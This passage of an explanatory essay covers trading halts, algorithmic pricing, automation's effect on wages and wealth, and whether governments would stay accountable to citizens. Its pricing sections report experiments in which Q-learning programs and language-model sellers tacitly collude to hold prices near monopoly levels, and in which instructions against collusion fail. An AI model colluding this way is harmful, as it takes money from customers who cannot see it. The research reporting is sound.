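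The evidence on trading halts is mixed. Prices in the E-mini steadied as soon as trading resumed, but this was a single event with no comparison case, and buyers might have returned without the pause. The pause also covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling after it. On 24 August 2015, the new price bands triggered more than 1,200 halts. Many were in funds that traders value from the prices of other shares, so the halts made those funds harder to price. China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market in January 2016 and suspended it the same week, after critics argued that investors were rushing to sell before it halted trading.

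### How software can learn to keep prices high

Software that sets shop prices could erode human control less visibly than a market crash does, by keeping prices a little higher than competition would allow.

If four identical sellers each have a cost of 1 per unit, competition in the standard model for these experiments leads them to charge 1.33 and each earn 0.08 per period. Acting as a monopoly, they would charge 2.05 and each earn 0.20. But a seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 earns 0.34, while the other three earn 0.08 each. If the others respond by going back to 1.33 for good, the price-cutter gains 0.14 once and then loses 0.12 in every later period, so it is worse off after two periods of retaliation. High prices can therefore last without any agreement if each seller expects the others to retaliate, which economists call tacit collusion.

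Calvano and co-authors tested in 2020 whether software could get there by itself. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table with an estimate of long-run profit for every price it might charge in every situation. Here the situation is the sellers' most recent prices. After each period the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

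The number α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate. It sometimes tries a random price instead, but does so less often as training goes on.

Two pricing programs that could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate settled on prices above the competitive level. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. When researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to their earlier prices over several periods.

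Critics doubt that this carries over to real shops, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. At one price change a day, 500,000 periods would take more than 1,300 years, though a company could train its software in a simulation first. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that competitors could also exploit such programs easily.

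Others question whether the programs were colluding at all. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues, who found that programs can look collusive merely because they stopped experimenting too early. Asker and colleagues found that the result depends on the software's design, particularly whether it also learns from what it would have earned at other prices. Better software may bring high prices down if they come from poor learning, but could make them last if they come from learned retaliation.

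### Petrol stations and landlords

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to the competition authority. Assad and co-authors used these data to study areas with two competing stations. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software (by about 28% in a 2020 version of the paper), but not when only one did. The increase began roughly a year after adoption. This pattern fits collusion better than it fits good demand forecasting, which should help a station whatever its neighbour uses.

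The researchers could not see which stations had bought software, though, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. They could not inspect the algorithms either, because the companies keep them secret. The models may also be unreadable, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

Fast repricing can also raise prices, even when the algorithms don't learn. Brown and MacKay showed that when some sellers can reprice faster than others, all sellers charge more. For example, a shop that changes its prices weekly gains little from a discount if its rival's software will match it within the hour.

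The software company RealPage collected confidential data from competing US landlords and used it to recommend rents to each of them. Tenants could not see the data behind their rents. The US Justice Department sued in August 2024, and the two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025, before any trial, so the case did not produce a ruling on whether the software had raised rents unlawfully. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when it recommends rents, to train its models only on confidential data at least 12 months old, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

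Antitrust law can encourage secrecy. Fish and her co-authors cite a law firm that advises clients to publish nothing about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could treat the information as a signal to competitors. The advice may be sound for each company, but it makes it harder for customers to find out how companies set their prices.

### Language models as sellers

Language models are already trained, which removes one of the objections to Calvano's result. Fish and colleagues put two sellers run by GPT-4 into the same kind of market for 300 periods. They instructed each model to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Each model was given up to 100 periods of past prices and its own results, and could leave notes for itself.

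The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One repeated the importance of profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first produced clearly higher prices and profits close to a monopoly's. A manager could easily choose the first wording without realising that it affects customers.

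To look for a cause, Fish and her co-authors rewound the runs to an early period and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. Such notes therefore affect prices, but concern about price wars probably explains only part of the behaviour, since just 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned them. It is unknown why ordinary training produces this caution. This is the clearest example here of a model whose reasoning cannot be read. The pattern held when the researchers switched to the newer GPT-5.2.

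All of these sellers used the same model, but real competitors may buy from different suppliers. Lee therefore tested markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four companies, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination. The table scales profit so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Who runs the four sellers | Average price | Profit score |
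|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. A market with one of each model came close, but pairing Gemini with Claude produced more collusion than either model did on its own. In the GPT-only market, prices drifted so high that customers left, which hurt both buyers and sellers. The models' plans contained no profit calculations, only rules about staying near the other sellers' prices.

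A real company would probably catch the GPT problem because its profits would collapse. It would not have that reason to investigate the Claude result, where profits are high and only customers lose. However, Lee simulated customers with an equation, and no new seller could enter the market to undercut the others. The models were also small and used little or no reasoning, so the ranking may not hold for stronger versions.

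### Language models as buyers

Customers can also delegate their shopping to AI agents. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The best models made close to ideal purchases when the search tool found the right businesses, but they did much worse as the number of options grew. Every model tended to accept the first offer it received, so replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than offering better quality did. A customer who sees only the finished purchase would not know if a better offer arrived later.

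Businesses could learn to exploit the biases of AI shoppers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which sellers and shopping platforms each learned separately, without any agreement, to profit from these biases in complementary ways at consumers' expense.

*Institutional AI*, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, also tested two remedies for collusion between AI sellers. According to Lee's summary, telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an enforcement mechanism outside the models did. This suggests companies and regulators cannot rely on instructions alone, though the markets were again simulated and had only two sellers.

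Evidence from real markets is thin. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who asked for them, and lost money. Fish and her co-authors report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that markups grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing. That doesn't show that the software caused the growth, since companies with rising markups may be more likely to invest in it.

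### When people got control back

People recovered fastest where they could stop the system, someone had the authority to do it, and records showed what had happened. In the E-mini market, the exchange could halt trading, had a rule for doing so, and kept a record of each trade by account. The stock exchanges could also reverse some of the damage, and that evening they cancelled the trades made at prices 60% or more away from normal.

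Knight had detailed records, and its staff could have disconnected the server, but nobody had clear orders to do it. The staff regained control of the software within an hour but could not undo the trades. By the following summer, Knight had merged with another trading company.

The government took much longer to intervene in the rental market. RealPage's customers had used its rent recommendations for years before the Justice Department sued, and the settlement affects future rents but provides no refunds for rent already paid.

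The increase in German fuel stations' margins was harder to notice than the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when anyone could see that something had gone wrong by comparing a share's price with its price twenty minutes earlier. A driver has no competitive price to compare with the one on the pump, and can't easily tell an extra cent or two of margin from a change in the cost of oil. The station owner sees higher profits and has no reason to complain. Economists found the increase only because German law required stations to report their prices, and they still had to guess which stations used software to set them.

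## Would automation concentrate income and wealth?

Higher profit margins at German petrol stations moved money from drivers to the stations' owners. The second step in the argument is the claim that automation will move income towards owners across whole economies.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software. Wealth is the value of everything people own, minus their debts. Where a few people own most of the capital, a fall in the labour share generally makes incomes less equal.

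Economists disagree about whether AI will cause such a fall. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes three views of the future of work, in which AI hollows out jobs, gradually reshapes them or creates new ones. Tawil adds that AI could do all three at once.

### How workers lose tasks and gain new ones

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation displaces workers from some tasks. It also raises productivity, which makes goods cheaper and can increase demand for the work that people still do. Firms also create new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines.

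Suppose an economy spends the same amount on each of 100 tasks, and people do 60 of them. The labour share is 60%. If machines take over ten of those tasks, it falls to 50%. Workers' total pay then stays the same only if output rises by 20%, because 50% of 120 equals 60% of 100. Automation that is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces won't raise output that much, so it lowers wages. If ten old machine tasks later become obsolete and ten new human tasks replace them, the labour share returns to 60%.

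Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred from industry-level data that US employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because machines had displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while firms had created fewer new tasks for people and productivity had grown less.

The hopeful part of this model depends on people being better than machines at the new tasks. The economist Laurence Kotlikoff doubts that they will be. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, he objects that an earlier version of the model assumes only humans can develop new tasks, whereas AI already helps to invent drugs. His objection is only partly right, because wages depend on who performs a task, not on who thought of it. An AI system could invent a treatment that only a nurse can give, and a person could invent a service that software provides from the start.

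### How easily machines can replace people

Economists measure how easily machines can replace workers with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. The standard formula for output is:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a sets the weight of capital. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula takes a simpler form and the shares never change.) If competition pays workers and owners what an extra unit of labour or capital adds to output, then:

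labour income ÷ capital income = [(1 − a)/a] × (K/L)^(−ρ)

Start with a labour share of 60%, so that this ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. Now give each worker ten times as much capital. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ratio rises tenfold to 15, which makes the labour share 15/16, or about 94%. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and the ratio falls to 1.5/√10, or 0.47, which makes the labour share about 32%. The same formula gives the change in everyone's income:

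| After a tenfold rise in capital per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 94% | 32% |
| Output | 1.6 times as high | 3.5 times as high |
| Wages | 2.4 times as high | 1.9 times as high |
| Total income of capital owners | 0.24 times as high | 5.9 times as high |

With the low elasticity, owners have ten times as many machines but earn about a quarter of what they did before, because there aren't enough workers to use them. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compare this to piling up hammers without hands to hold them.

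With the high elasticity, wages almost double even though the labour share falls by nearly half, so a falling labour share does not by itself show that workers are getting poorer. This outcome resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people have more to spend but a smaller role in the economy.

The elasticity also affects how much machines can raise output. With σ at 0.5, even infinitely many machines would raise output by only 67% in this example, but with σ at 2 there is no limit. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) notes that growth driven by capital typically needs an elasticity above 1. It also describes how AI that learns from data could cause runaway growth, because data and capital each help produce more of the other. Either alone would give only finite growth.

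Many estimates for past decades put the elasticity below 1, though some are higher. They are based on machines that still needed people to run them, so they are weak evidence about machines that don't. The formula is also limited because it holds the weights fixed while the amount of capital changes. Under those conditions more capital can never lower wages, but AI could lower them by changing which tasks machines can do.

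### Why wages could rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models that kind of change. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task a person can.

A small example shows how wages behave. Suppose an economy has 50 workers and makes a single product. Making each unit takes ten tasks, and a worker or a machine can do one task a day. Workers can do all ten tasks, but machines can do only some.

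| Tasks machines can do | Number of machines | Units made per day | Daily wage, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 80 | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 80 | 13 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 300 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 300 | 35 | 0.10 |

In the first two rows, workers are scarce and some machines stand idle. The machines' owners compete to rent them out for almost nothing, so nearly all the output goes to workers. Automating a sixth task raises wages because the same 50 people can concentrate on four tasks instead of five.

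Once machines can do eight tasks, the other two need only 26 workers. The remaining 24 have to do tasks that machines can also do, and since any worker could be one of the 24, everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. Wages recover in the fourth row because there are enough machines for every worker to do one of the two human tasks. In the last row, there are no human tasks left. Output is the highest in the table, but the wage is back at 0.10, and adding machines will no longer raise it.

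Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios with a fuller model, in which the economy saves and builds machines over time. In their baseline AGI scenario, machines take over every task within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete, while output eventually grows 18% a year. In an aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In a third scenario, an initial burst of automation also makes wages collapse, but they recover later because machines still cannot do a long tail of tasks. In the fourth, traditional automation continues.

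Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that the outcome depends on how complex human work can get and how fast AI improves. If task complexity has an upper limit, machines eventually reach it. If it doesn't, wages depend on whether automation lowers them faster than capital accumulation raises them. Wages can fall even if full automation never happens, as long as automation is fast enough.

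Nobody knows whether human work has such a limit. The simulations take their 20-year and 5-year periods from AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's range for the arrival of AGI, so they show what would follow from his dates but aren't evidence for them. They also show that rising wages early in a wave of automation offer little reassurance about wages later.

### Whether the richest would keep pulling ahead

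A fall in wages affects wealth as well as income, because people who earn less can save less. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that, without strong redistribution or a shock such as a large war, wealth tends to become ever more unequal because the rich save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns on their savings.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate was probably wrong about the past but right about the future. In the past, as capital accumulated, each machine became less valuable and workers became more valuable, which limited owners' gains. Full automation would remove that limit, since machines could work without people. If one family's wealth then grew by 7% a year and everyone else's by 4%, the ratio of the family's wealth to everyone else's would grow about 17-fold in a century.

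On a podcast by the research organisation Forethought, Trammell also discussed why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones. One reason to expect this is that poor countries have often attracted factories with cheap labour, which would be worth little to firms that no longer hire people. He said that wealth is already becoming more concentrated as investment returns move into private hands, and that inheritance would matter far more if nobody could get rich by working.

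In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes both the claim that the labour share will go to zero and the claim that a global tax on capital would then be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them false or absurd.

According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to assume that AI would dominate the world while property law stays as it is. Shares in an AI company are worth something only if courts, governments and the AI systems themselves respect them. Thompson also points out that people found other valuable work after most farm jobs disappeared. That is a good reason to expect new jobs after partial automation, but a much weaker one after full automation,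 in which machines would take the new jobs too.

So the forecast of runaway inequality depends on automation being nearly complete. In the fourth row of the factory table, workers earned the highest wage even though they did only two of the ten tasks. But a more limited version of the forecast is easier to defend, since the richest could pull ahead for decades while people still had jobs.

### How automation could make later generations poorer

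All these models assume that somebody saves enough to build the machines. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) examines what happens if falling wages leave people unable to save that much. The paper's 2018 revision describes an economy with two products. "Corn" stands for mass-produced goods, which take only machinery and code to make, and "prayers" stand for personal services, which take only human work. Everyone lives for two periods of 30 to 40 years each, working and saving in the first and spending everything in the second, so nobody leaves an inheritance.

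The researchers then make code more durable, so that 70% of it remains useful in the next period instead of none. The effects come in stages:

1. Programmers' work becomes more valuable because it lasts. Wages rise 7.6%, and national income peaks at 7.8% above its starting level.
2. Old code piles up and does the work that new programmers would have done. Many of them go back to providing services, which lowers wages there too.
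3. Young people earn less, and they put part of their savings into buying the rights to old code. They therefore buy less machinery.
4. With too little machinery to run, the better software no longer makes up for the loss. National income ends 4.2% below where it started.

People who are young when the change happens gain the equivalent of a 14.2% rise in lifetime consumption, while those born much later lose the equivalent of 16.5%. Labour's share of income falls from 75% to 57.5% because more income goes to the owners of code, much of which was written by people who have since died.

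This result depends on how much young people save:

| Long-run change | Young people save 20% of their income | Young people save 85% of their income |
|---|---|---|
| National income | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Wages | −24.8% | −2.2% |
| Physical capital | about −65% | −35.8% |

A saving rate of 85% is far higher than workers in any country manage, so the second column shows how sensitive the model is rather than a likely alternative. The decline also depends on how well code can replace machinery. If the two are perfect substitutes, adding code doesn't make new code less valuable, and the decline never starts.

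Benzell and colleagues say there is strong evidence that most families do not save for their descendants. Trammell and Patel's argument depends on rich families passing fortunes down for generations. Both patterns could exist in the same country, in which case a few dynasties would own the machines and everyone else's children would start with nothing.

In the model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation hurts exposed households in the baseline case. In a more optimistic case, AI raises productivity more and makes far less existing equipment obsolete. Households then save more, and capital, output and total consumption all grow.

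An economy could also shrink because people stop buying things. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. If machines replace all the workers, the workers can't buy anything, so the island sells only the 200 items a day that the owners want, although its machines could supply 10,000.

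He illustrates this with a model in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and owners spend 20. Output is initially 100 and the labour share is 60%. AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and prices by 30%. Lower prices encourage people to buy a little more, so spending that doesn't depend on income rises from 38 to 40. But most income now goes to owners, who spend little of it, so total spending falls and output drops to about 52.

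The key assumption is that owners soon have everything they want. If spending that doesn't depend on income doubled to about 76 instead of rising to 40, output would stay the same. Imas thinks the conditions for a shrinking economy are too extreme, since people keep finding new things to buy and governments would probably step in. He makes the same point about *Robots Are Us*, where a single period lasts long enough for several changes of policy. He still expects weak demand to slow growth from AI, and warns that workers could suffer badly even while output rises.

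### What could keep incomes more equal

The factory example also shows why automation might affect the economy slowly. When machines could do eight of the ten tasks, 200 machines were enough to keep every worker busy on the other two, and the next 100 added nothing. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls tasks like those two "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to do the slow parts of the work themselves.

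Jones thinks weak links will delay large effects, possibly for decades, but will not prevent them. In the published version, which appeared in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), he says that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He discloses that Anthropic approached him about a job after he finished the paper, and that he has been an employee there since June 2026.

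When a task that limits output still needs people (a "weak link"), wages rise only for those who can do it, and only while they are scarce. If the remaining human task is repairing robots, repairers will do well at first, but an accountant who cannot retrain will gain nothing. If everyone can repair robots, so many people may compete for the work that wages stay low until there are enough robots to provide work for them all.

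People may keep doing some tasks because customers prefer it or because machines do them badly. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an Oxford economist's article in The Korea Times, argues that AI will do little for productivity in care, construction and hospitality. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the US and UK economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20%. However, the article also reports an estimate that up to half of US and UK jobs are vulnerable to automation, so the effects could spread well beyond those three sectors.

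Demand for human services protects incomes only if people keep spending on them. Benzell and colleagues test this in a version of their model where automation otherwise raises long-run income. When consumers cut the share of their budgets spent on human services from a half to a quarter, national income falls by 30.3%.

Cheap AI could also spread the gains among people who own no shares. Suppose that a human translator charges $100 for a document and software can translate it at a cost of $2. A company with no competitors might charge $90 and keep almost all the saving. If ten companies compete, the price should fall towards $2, and customers will keep almost all the saving instead. Owning an AI company is then much less profitable than you would expect from how useful the technology is, although the owners of scarce inputs such as land and energy may still collect part of the gain. Income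 statistics can leave out much of the benefit to customers, since a cheaper translation doesn't raise anyone's pay.

The translator has still lost the $100. Competition determines whether customers or owners gain from the machine, but it doesn't give displaced workers another income. Competition can also fail, as it did in the simulated markets of Fish and colleagues, where pricing software kept prices high without any agreement between sellers.

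Weaker intellectual property rules are one way to encourage competition. Benzell and colleagues found that letting firms use one another's code for free brings in more small firms and makes markets less concentrated. They also found that it makes later generations more likely to end up poorer.

### What the data show so far

These models describe possible futures, and current data can test only their early stages. In the United States, the labour share of business-sector income fell by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, a decade before language models came into wide use. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton (2020) found no comparable fall in most other large advanced economies after treating housing and self-employment consistently. The International Labour Organization estimates that the global labour share fell by 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, and that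 almost 40% of that decline occurred in the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022.

Machines may still have contributed to the fall in the American labour share, since firms were automating factories and offices long before they had AI. Economists have also blamed competition from imports, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable firms that employ few people. German and French companies could buy the same machines as American companies, so technology alone cannot easily explain why the labour share fell much more in one country than in others.

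Wealth is much more concentrated than income. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorest half of humanity. The Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity* reports that the richest tenth own 75% of all wealth, and that in almost every region the top 1% own more than the bottom 90%.

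The Wire, which also covered the report, says the top 0.001% held about 4% of the world's wealth in 1995 and about 6% in 2025, with their share rising steadily in between. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so about 27 of those 30 years had passed before most firms could use a system like it. Tax policy, inheritance and rising share and property prices all affected wealth over the whole period.

AI may already be affecting wealth through share prices, before it replaces many workers. Investors pay more for shares in AI companies because they expect large profits. This makes existing shareholders richer at once, but they can lose the gain if prices fall. The Korea Times article puts spending on AI infrastructure at $2.4 trillion and predicts a crash. Because the rich own most shares, a crash could make wealth look more equal for a while without giving anyone a higher wage or more control over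 the economy.

The clearest early evidence on jobs concerns young workers. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. After generative AI spread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. Pay changed little, so firms seemed to be adjusting by hiring fewer beginners. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", the employment gap for young workers was 19%.

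The comparison covers different jobs within the same company, so it accounts for problems that affect the whole firm, such as a fall in sales, but it can't rule out every other cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back, perhaps starting with their least experienced staff. The researchers found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

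If AI is the main cause of the hiring slump, the harm could outlast the slump, because firms that stop hiring junior programmers will later run short of senior ones.

Overall employment figures are less useful for detecting AI's effect. In a speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr pointed out that the United States had created almost no jobs over the previous year, but that the labour force had hardly grown either. Unemployment was close to what many economists consider its long-run level. When few people join the labour force, the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment from rising, so weak job creation could continue for years even if AI replaced nobody.

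## Would governments still answer to citizens they no longer need?

Workers who lose out to machines could still vote for a government that taxes the machines' owners and shares out the money. This works only if governments keep listening to voters. The third step in the argument is the claim that they would listen less because they would no longer need most people's work.

Kulveit and colleagues build this claim on political history, in four steps:

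1. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, to serve as soldiers and officials, and to obey most laws without coercion.
2. Citizens could withhold these things, so rulers had to offer something in return.
3. AI could supply much of the revenue, administration and force instead.
4. Citizens would then have less to bargain with, even if elections continued.

### How being needed gives people leverage

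The second step draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that war forced European rulers to bargain. Armies cost more than a king could raise from his own lands, so he needed money and recruits from subjects who could resist. In return, his subjects won assemblies, legal rights and eventually public services. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to education, because a state that competes economically needs educated workers. They cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies whose investment in education and the rule of law helped turn them into democracies two generations later.

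Governments depend on citizens most directly to serve as soldiers and police. If a government badly mistreats the people its security forces come from, those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Individual officers can also refuse an order. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. An autonomous weapon would carry out such an order unless somebody had designed it not to.

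Money works in a similar way. Take a government that raises 45 of every 100 in its budget from people's work. If half the workforce goes on strike, it loses 22.5, so it would do better to grant a demand that costs 10. If work supplies only 5 of the 100, the same strike costs 2.5 and the government can sit it out. (A real strike would also stop production and reduce other taxes, but that too matters less when machines do the producing.)

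Elections give people a separate kind of leverage, since voters can remove a government whether or not it needs their work. But a ruling party that wants to ignore a result needs judges, clerks and police officers to go along with it. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive in form while governments find it easier to roll back civil liberties.

Being needed has often not been enough to win people rights, so the history is less tidy than the four steps suggest. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no rights. The Soviet Union needed nearly everyone's labour but for decades gave nobody a real vote. Swiss women had worked and paid taxes for generations before they could vote in federal elections in 1971. People gained leverage when they could also refuse to cooperate as a group and survive the consequences. Automation could therefore take away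 something citizens need to bargain, but this doesn't show that economic need won them their rights.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the argument to any powerful organisation, including companies. Its name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries with large oil or mineral reserves to grow slowly and leave their citizens poor.

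Drago and Laine treat public spending as an investment. A government that taxes a varied economy builds schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI companies pay most of the tax, that return disappears. Drago and Laine point out that parents may still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to fund the schools.

They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. AI could replace even the officials and soldiers whom oil states still employ. And because AI can't run out as oil can, governments would have less reason to develop other industries. Governments also compete with one another, so a country that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind one that didn't.

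This explains why a government might want to stop spending on people, but not why voters would let it. Drago and Laine say powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. Automation directly removes the first reason, but the second lasts as long as elections or revolts can still bring a government down. Drago and Laine also credit Enlightenment ideas and growing affluence with making states care more about people over the past few centuries. They expect AI to increase affluence and to affect those ideas in a complicated way. Their forecast requires the lost financial incentive to outweigh everything else, and their evidence that it could comes from oil states.

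### How much tax comes from work today

Drago and Laine see a warning sign that the curse is taking hold when a country's revenue looks more like an oil state's than like the average for the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies. The figures below come from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025).

| Share of tax revenue in 2023 | OECD average | United States | Norway | Chile |
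|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7% | 40.0% | 23.0% | 9.3% |
| Social security contributions | 25.5% | 23.5% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% | 8.6% | 28.8% | 25.3% |
| VAT and other taxes on consumption | 31.3% | 16.6% | 23.0% | 54.2% |

The first two rows add up to 49% for the average country, but that includes income tax on dividends, rents and pensions as well as on work. The OECD (2025) separated these sources for 29 countries in a companion chapter. In 15 of them, employees' pay accounted for between 60% and 80% of personal income tax. If that range applies to the average country, and all social security contributions count as taxes on work, then taxes on work provide about 40% to 45% of tax revenue, before adding what the self-employed pay.

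Governments show little sign so far of needing workers less. Between 1965 and 2023, social security contributions rose from 4.5% to 8.8% of GDP on average, while corporate taxes rose from 2.1% to 3.8%. The OECD reports that employees' share of personal income tax fell in most countries between 2011 and 2023, as the shares from capital and self-employment grew. But total personal income tax revenue rose over the same period.

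Chile is an awkward case for the theory because it is a working democracy that gets only 15% of its tax revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions. But more than half of its tax revenue comes from taxes on what people buy, and most people shop with their wages, so the Chilean state still depends on its workers, though less directly.

Governments could not keep taxing work at today's level if the labour share collapsed. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a state can raise from labour:

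maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε describes how strongly the amount of taxable work responds to tax. If ε is 1 and workers receive 60% of income, the state can raise at most 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%, of GDP. That is slightly more than the average OECD country collects from all taxes. If workers receive 10%, the maximum is about 9%.

Irwin and his co-authors therefore favour taxes on consumption, including a charge on the use of AI models. These taxes could keep a government solvent, but they wouldn't restore citizens' leverage if citizens paid them out of state benefits, because the government would only be collecting its own money back.

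Automation might leave some governments poor rather than independent of their citizens. Irwin and his co-authors note that multinational companies can book their profits in low-tax countries. If a foreign company's software replaced a state's workers, the state could lose its labour taxes and collect little from the company. It would have less reason to invest in its people, and less money to buy the machines that could replace its officials and soldiers.

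### What the oil states show

Oil states offer a partial test of the argument. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, a 2001 paper by the political scientist Michael Ross, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, after accounting for income and several other differences. Ross suggested that oil money lets governments tax lightly and hand out favours, pay for stronger security forces, and avoid the social changes that usually come with economic growth. He reviewed later research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and concluded that there was robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

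Dependence on oil could be correlated with dictatorship without causing it. A dictator may scare off every other industry, leaving the country dependent on oil. Or some lasting feature of a country, such as its colonial history, may explain both. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to rule out these possibilities in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself over time, so that unchanging features could not produce the result. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they classed 45 as helped or unaffected.

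Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also kept most of the profit from oil pumped in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and the money began to reach the state. Andersen and Ross therefore allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980:

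| Period | How often countries became democratic |
|---|---|
| 1940 to 1980 | Oil producers and other countries at almost the same rate |
| After 1980, counting countries with at least $100 of oil income per person as producers | Other countries at more than twice the producers' rate |
| After 1980, counting only those with at least $500 per person | Other countries at five times the producers' rate |

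Andersen and Ross found that the result also held when they used Haber and Menaldo's statistical model, and when they moved the break to any year between 1982 and 1990. They grant that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s.

They also object that the count of 53 countries has no comparison group. Even if everyone who takes a cold remedy feels better within a week, you can't tell whether the remedy worked without looking at people who didn't take it. Most oil countries became somewhat more democratic over time, but countries without oil democratized further and faster.

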